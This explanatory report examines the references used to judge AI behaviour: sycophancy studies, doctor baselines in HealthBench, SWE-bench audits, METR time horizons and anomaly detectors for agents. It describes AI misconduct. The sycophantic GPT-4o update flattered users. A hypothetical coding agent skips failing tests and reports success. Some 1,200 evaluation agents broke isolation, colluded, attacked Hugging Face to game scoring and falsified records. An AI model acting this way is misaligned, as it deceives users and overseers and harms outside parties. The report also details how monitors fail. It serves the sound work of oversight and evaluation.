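The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

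Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the company did not test for it before releases. It decided to release the update because of the users' positive reactions.

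OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. If people like flattery, a model that learns to flatter will also pass a test based on what they like, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. The expert testers had different tastes from users, and someone should have investigated why they were uneasy about a model that users liked. But one case doesn't show that testers' hunches are better than measurements, since testers may feel just as uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

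OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to block releases over problems with deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, give spot checks more weight, and let some users volunteer for earlier trials.

### Comparing models with strangers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The table gives the models' average in three tests.

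| Test | Cases | Human comparison | People endorse | Models endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | Top-voted Reddit replies and advice columnists | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | The community's verdict | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | None | – | 47% |

The study's headline finding is that models endorsed users "49% more often than humans", but this appears to be a gap in percentage points. For personal advice, people endorsed users 39% of the time and models did so 87% of the time, more than twice as often. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human figure. In one case, a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home,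 while GPT-4o took the user's side.

The advice test is the strongest of the three, although it counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model. Cheng and colleagues also counted the other replies in various ways, and report that models still endorsed users far more than people did.

The Reddit test is harder to interpret. The human figure is 0% because Cheng and colleagues (2025, preprint) selected only posts whose writers the community had condemned. They took the top comment as the verdict and had each model answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", in the forum's cruder terms. A model that answered at random would clear half of these posters, and the models cleared 51% on average. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, the test would also need posts whose writers the community had cleared. A flattering model would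 clear nearly all of those posters, while a model with poor judgement would condemn many.

Online verdicts have some advantages as a standard, because strangers have little to lose by disagreeing and the votes draw on many readers. But Reddit voters know only one side of the story, and they have chosen to visit a forum for judging people. They may also upvote a comment for being witty or harsh. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may reflect the norms of one population, and say their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. But crowdworkers are strangers too, and a user's friends would probably have been more supportive than either group. The comparison is good evidence that models agree with users far more than strangers do, but it doesn't show that 39% is the right rate. Cheng and colleagues also say explicitly that they did not aim to define ideal behaviour.

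Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told either to approve or to disapprove of the participant's actions. Participants who talked to the approving version came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the disapproving one. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

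Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Nobody knew who was right in those conflicts either, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. But participants rated the approving chatbot higher even though its approval was not based on who was right, which is a serious problem for any reference built from users' ratings.

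### Doctors as the reference

Experts should be harder to please than users, at least about facts. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses doctors to set the standard and to provide answers for comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 health conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones a reply meets.

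OpenAI compared doctors with its models from September 2024. The doctors' unaided replies scored lowest, but doctors could improve a model's draft by editing it. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors, and doctors' edits no longer improved the newest models' answers.

The successor, HealthBench Professional, covers 525 conversations with clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that, for comparison, doctors answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the version of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. About a third of the conversations came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which if anything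 should have favoured the human answers.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison judged by doctors rather than an AI grader. One group of doctors wrote answers without AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared them with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the doctors' answers on every criterion, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context.

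Doctors also disagree about what counts as a good answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors of whether a reply met a criterion. The doctors were split in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. The actual agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

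Replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. Most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying the missing facts, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

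### After the models score higher

Doctors' written answers, like any reference that a system has overtaken, can still help to find a model's errors but are no longer a good training target. Doctors also remain useful as judges, because doctors wrote the scoring criteria. A model that scores above doctors meets those criteria more often than doctors' own answers do. This can happen because a doctor may forget to ask about pregnancy when drafting a reply, but include the question when writing criteria for others.

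How much better the models are depends on the scoring, and researchers have raised several objections to it.

*A model grader may favour its own answers or those of related models.* Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Better answers can't explain this bias, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answers. HealthBench uses an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI models, although its grader decides whether a reply meets a criterion, which may leave less room for favouritism than ranking does.

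*Longer answers can score higher.* *ConRub-Med* (2026) explains that when criteria can only be met or unmet, an answer that mentions more things has more chances to score, even if some of what it mentions is wrong. HealthBench Professional corrects for this with a length penalty, which *MDIA* (2026) gives as 0.0000294 per character beyond 2,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses about seven points out of 100. But some questions need long answers, so no single rate can be right for every question.

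*The criteria also have flaws.* Some give full credit for doing "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such bundles into separate items and regraded the same answers from six models. Scores fell by about one to three points overall for most models, but the ranking stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini did not regrade the doctors' answers. A shift of a few points could matter to the 4.4-point gap between doctors and the basic GPT-5.4, but it is unlikely to close the 15.3-point gap between doctors and the clinicians' version.

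OpenAI itself said of the original HealthBench that doctors rarely write chat replies. A doctor who would quickly reassure or refer a patient in person may score badly on a written reply, so the results don't show that models are better at medicine as a whole.

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) make the more basic complaint that medical AI research treats opinions and guidelines as the truth about treatments instead of looking at what happened to patients. This makes it hard to recognise a model that makes better judgements than the experts.

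### Disagreement about values

More information often reduces disagreement between doctors, but it may not reduce disagreement about how to comfort a grieving friend. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement among labellers can reflect ambiguity or different values as well as mistakes, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. In the many ratings collected for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), people often disagreed about which reply to the same open-ended question was better.

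Suppose 60% of users want blunt feedback and 40% want gentle feedback. A model that follows the majority suits 60% of them. A model that copies the pooled replies is blunt 60% of the time with everyone, so its replies suit the user only 52% of the time. A model that gives each user the style they want suits everyone, but its average KL divergence from the pooled reference is 0.67 nats, so a detector might flag it as anomalous. If each group had its own reference, the divergence would be zero.

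Mixing the votes can also distort what a reward model learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the model to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

If every group has its own reference, a model may learn to give each group the facts that group wants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. With the profile, the models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often. Separate references therefore make sense for matters like tone, level of detail and religious practice, but a single reference makes more sense for facts and safety.

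Deciding which disagreements are about values itself takes judgement. One practical test is to give people the missing facts and ask them again later. If each person's answer stays the same, the disagreement is probably about values. If their answers change at random, they may not have had a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who have to choose will give a rating even when they are unsure.

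### Validating a reference for dialogue

A flattery test can present the same work or the same dispute from opposite sides. For example, one user submits an essay as their own and another submits it as a rival's, or a husband and wife describe the same argument in separate conversations. The system's assessment should be the same in both versions, though its tone can differ. The test also needs cases in which the user is right, because a model that always disagrees would otherwise get a perfect score. If the product uses profiles and past conversations, the test should include them. The developer should run the test on the reference as well as on the system, since a reference that flatters will make the system's flattery look normal.

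The developer can test whether length affects the score by asking for short and long versions of an answer with the same content and comparing their scores. Both human reviewers and AI graders need this test.

Reviewers should differ in ways that matter to the question. A dispute between a landlord and a tenant, for example, should be reviewed by both landlords and tenants. Some reviewers should judge as the user and others as an outsider, because it is hard to notice flattery when you are the one being flattered. AI judges should come from several companies, and none should grade its own model's answers. The developer should report each group's verdicts before pooling them, so that readers can see disagreements like the one between OpenAI's users and its expert testers.

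What happened to users afterwards is the most useful evidence, but also the slowest to collect. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a model and ask them a few weeks later whether they had resolved a conflict, seen a doctor or regretted a decision. If users give one version higher ratings but do better with the other, the ratings should not decide which version to release. The effects of advice are probably small, so the study would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of people who resolve a conflict would take about 10,000 users per version, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

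## Human work and past runs as references for software agents

Overseers get evidence from a software agent much sooner than from a study that surveys chatbot users weeks later. The agent is a language model with tools that reads the state of a computer, takes an action such as a click or a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it decides the task is finished. By then it has changed files, sent messages or run tests, and someone can inspect the results the same day.

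A normal route to those results is harder to define. If a task takes 18 steps and each step has two equally good actions, there are $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, good routes. An agent that picks between the good actions at random will match one person's recorded route only about once in 262,000 attempts, even though it never makes a mistake.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and look up less. A very short or fast run is therefore not suspicious in itself.

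The opposite problem is a run that goes wrong although every step looks normal. *TrajAD* (2026) gives the example of redundant actions that are plausible one at a time but wasteful overall. A more serious case would be an agent that opens a customer file, compresses it and uploads it to an outside server. Each action is routine in some task. Comparing occupancy instead of single actions helps in principle, but two long runs seldom pass through the same situations, so there are few shared situations to count.

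Developers can take a reference for agents from recordings of people using computers, from human solutions and the tests written for them, or from logs of earlier agent runs.

### Recorded human computer use

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 recorded tasks. Students, annotation companies and people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific installed a tool that recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. They chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 popular programs and websites. The average task took 18.6 steps. The recording took six months and cost about $20,000.

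Before the final checks, 82 of the 634 participants, from three groups, had supplied half of the recordings, while the 294 participants from Prolific had supplied 5%. A policy trained to imitate this dataset would mostly learn the habits of a few dozen people.

Earlier projects had asked for recordings without any wrong steps. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement so that agents could learn to recover from mistakes. Reviewers graded every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent based on its clarity, variety and complexity, so the grades don't measure how often errors occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later compared the screen before and after each action, and agents were not trained on the steps it judged wrong or redundant. An overseer who wanted to use the recordings as a reference would need to know what share of steps the model rejected. They would also need people to check a sample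 of the steps it passed, because saving over the wrong file can look much the same on screen as saving over the right one.

Reviewers rightly rejected any task that contained private information, so the reference has no examples of people handling passwords or bank details. Wang and colleagues also warn that participants may not have known the most effective method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a script. An agent that renames 200 files with one command would look very different from a person renaming them by hand.

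The recording process can also change behaviour or discard part of it. *MolmoWeb* (2026) had workers wait after each action until the page had loaded and the tool had taken a screenshot, and warned them if they went too fast. The pauses in those recordings therefore don't show how long people normally think before clicking. *CUA-Suite* (2026) objects that datasets like Wang and colleagues' reduce behaviour to separate actions with a few screenshots and lose what happens on screen in between. It offers 55 hours of continuous video instead. The difference would matter for a reference meant to show where people hesitate, but less for one that only records which button they press.

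A model trained by plain behaviour cloning on about 27,000 AgentNet recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. Results improved greatly after Claude wrote out reasoning for each recorded step. The largest model reached 45.0%, though other changes to the training also contributed. A reference policy built this way copies people's actions, but the explanations it learns for them come from another model.

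For testing, Wang and colleagues took 100 tasks and listed several acceptable actions at each step. A click counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right area of the screen. These rules allow harmless differences from what the recorded person did, but only along the recorded route. An agent that starts from a different menu soon reaches a screen that has no list of acceptable actions.

### Human solutions and their tests

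Checking the finished work avoids the problem of there being many routes to a good result, as long as the check accepts every good result. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes real bug reports and the fixes that human programmers made. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix passes all the tests, including tests that accompanied the human fix and that the agent never sees. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

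OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the findings of a closer review of some of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
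| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently | 286 flagged by an automatic filter |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 249 by engineers, 200 by AI agents and a researcher |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 34% or 27% |
| Decision | Stop reporting scores, recommend SWE-Bench Pro | Withdraw that recommendation |

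The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, so this doesn't mean that most of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. But even 16% is a lot for a set that three experts had already checked.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests call a new function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out, such as a description of one bug with tests for three. In both cases, the human fix has become the standard for every solution, although the programmer who wrote it was only trying to solve a problem.

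Some models had also been exposed to the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which named a setting that the tests required. An agent can therefore match the human reference by reproducing it from memory.

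The SWE-Bench Pro audit shows that tests can be too weak as well as too strict. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Tests that let incomplete fixes through may be part of the reason. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. An overseer who uses only AI reviewers might miss more of the bad work that weak tests accept.

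### Timing skilled people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people finish in two and eight hours and a third gives up after 20, the recorded time is four hours. Including the third attempt as 20 hours would raise it to almost seven.

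ErnestScribbler (2026) measured the effect of such choices in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the successful times suggest. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's human baseline therefore seems good enough to show how fast agents are improving, but not to settle whether a particular agent can do a day's work.

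METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job, which is an error in the other direction. The hired professionals don't know the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer.

METR gives little weight to how often the people who attempted its tasks succeeded, arguing that they had poor incentives to finish long ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing agents with these imperfect human results is still better than requiring the same success rate, such as 50%, at every task length. This seems right for judging whether an agent is as reliable as a person, but a person who gives up because the pay is poor is a weak standard for reliability.

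Human references are more expensive to collect for longer tasks. The tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

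*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update from November 2026, extended the tests to much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates and that few of the tasks require judgement. In one that does, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff scored the designs, and none was good enough. For the longest and most open-ended work, METR is thus relying more on expert opinion than on records of people doing the task.

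### Logs of earlier runs

Logs of past runs come from the same kind of system as the agent under review, with similar tools and pace, so using them as a reference avoids many of the differences between agents and people. But someone has to define which logged runs are normal. Resembling many other runs and having valid steps are two different standards for this.

*TrajAD* uses the validity of each step as its reference. Its monitor lets an agent continue as long as every step so far is valid, and stops it before the next step when it finds an anomaly, such as an invented tool setting or an endless loop. On a test set of normal and anomalous runs, general-purpose language models had difficulty telling the two apart. A model trained for the task was better at detecting anomalies and finding the step where they began.

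*Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested the more obvious approach of measuring how closely a run resembles others. Standard software turns each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and flags runs that don't fit the pattern. This was ineffective because it didn't capture whether a plan suited its task or whether its steps followed sensibly from one another. The paper instead proposes a small neural network that processes the steps in order. It is more than 17 times faster than having a language model judge the run, which makes it practical to check an agent while it works.

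A detector based on resemblance flags a working route because it is new. A detector based on validity may also reject a valid step that is unlike the examples it learned from. These errors are more likely to stop a good run the longer it lasts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently, it will stop 17% of good runs that last 19 steps and 87% of those that last 200. Keeping the figure for 200-step runs below 1% would require an error rate of about one step in 20,000.

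A developer can measure such false alarms by leaving a whole method out of the detector's training logs, for example every run in which the agent wrote a script instead of using menus. The developer then counts how many of the successful script runs the detector flags.

### A coding agent that skips tests

Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix a bug and found that a test still failed. In 400 of them the agent marked the test to be skipped and reported success. In 580 it kept working on the code, and in 348 of those it got every test to pass. In the other 20 it stopped and asked a person.

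The company builds its reference from successful runs, counting a run as successful if its test report shows no failures. Skipped tests don't count as failures, so the reference includes all 400 runs with skipped tests as well as the 348 real repairs. This filter has raised the share of runs with skipped tests from 40% to 53% and removed every run in which the agent asked for help.

The detector scores an action $a$ as $-\log q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the action's share of the runs that the company kept. It assigns a share of 0.1% to actions that don't appear in those runs. It flags any score above 3, which corresponds to a share below about 5%.

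| Response to the failing test | Share of kept runs | Score | Flagged | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test and reports success | 53% | 0.6 | No | No |
| Repairs the code | 47% | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Asks a person | 0% | 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects a test that contradicts the specification, and explains why | 0% | 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the test | 0% | 6.9 | Yes | No |

Skipping the test gets the lowest score. The last three responses get the same score, although two are good and one is bad.

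Now the company switches to a better model. In the next 1,000 cases, the model repairs the code 800 times, skips the test 100 times, asks a person 60 times, corrects a faulty test 30 times and deletes a test 10 times. The detector raises 100 alarms, only 10 of them justified, and misses all 100 skipped tests.

The company needs a better way to decide which old runs were successful, because changing the threshold would not fix this. It can restore the original tests and run them on the code that each run produced. The 400 runs with skipped tests then fail. If the company rebuilds the reference from the 348 repairs and the 20 requests for help, asking a person scores 2.9, just below the alarm threshold, and skipping tests scores 6.9. On the same 1,000 new cases, the detector would raise 140 alarms, of which 110 would be justified. The other 30 would be for corrected tests, which a person would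 still have to review. OpenAI's audits suggest that faulty tests are common enough to make that review worthwhile.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

All of these references describe one person or one agent at a time. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents behaved in a way that none of these references describes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

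The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

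The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed assignments on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with that coordinator. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that put the recruits' own tasks at risk but gave the group information. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack quickly joined it. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought that it would help the other agents.

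Seventy thousand messages among 1,200 agents is about 58 each, or a dozen a day. That would be normal for an office worker, as would asking a colleague a question or sharing a file. Detectors that compared each agent's message count with a person's would probably have found nothing unusual. The professionals METR timed don't provide a better comparison, because they worked on self-contained tasks, whereas METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people. The closest human comparison might be a large company or an open-source project, but the people in those have reputations to protect and can lose their jobs.

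Comparing the agents with one another would also have failed once most of them had joined, because refusing had become the unusual choice. A reference that the developer updated daily from recent logs would have had the same fault. A simple rule that isolated agents should exchange no messages would have worked better, because the first message broke it, whatever people or earlier agents usually do.

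The investigators found small-scale false records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Any detector that learns from or reads logs needs records that the agents cannot change.

### Checks that do not depend on the reference

An overseer should check whether the agent did what it was asked to do, and also compare the whole state of the system before and after the run, including changed files, sent messages, new accounts and money spent. *AgentHorizon* (2026) provides a way to test whether reviewers notice these changes. Professional annotators designed pairs of almost identical computer tasks and recorded themselves doing both, producing 850 recordings. Completing one task when the instructions were for the other is a failure, and the annotators classified each such failure as a misunderstanding, a bad side effect or a critical mistake. For example, one task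 might be to archive last year's invoices and the other to archive all of them. A reviewer who only checks that last year's invoices are in the archive would pass a recording of either task. Real faults may be harder to find than these or other planted ones.

The tests should also include some impossible tasks, with "this can't be done" as the correct answer. OpenAI's agents received impossible tasks by accident, and faulty coding tests create more. If a developer counts every honest report of failure as a failed run, keeping only the successful logs will remove the behaviour an overseer most wants to see.

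Permission limits should be based on the task, not on what people or earlier agents usually did. Human programmers often have far more access than a given job requires, so a reference built from their work would make wide access look normal. A coding agent fixing one bug needs write access to one project, but not to its own logs or test results. A person can approve anything irreversible, such as deleting data or publishing a new version. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits so that they hold even when the agent has found a reason to ignore them.

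Limits also have to cover groups of agents. If each agent may send 20 requests to outside systems, 700 agents may send 14,000. An operator therefore needs a limit on the total and a way to stop all the agents at once.

Finally, the developer should retest whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. The same model can behave differently with different tools, so METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust the software around each new model before the main test. It also runs every task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, one run before a change and one after it will have different results half the time, even if the change had no effect.

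The detector needs testing, just as the agent does. The developer can keep a few hundred runs that people have judged good and repeat those tasks after each change. People can then check the new runs, and the developer can count how many of the good ones the detector flags.
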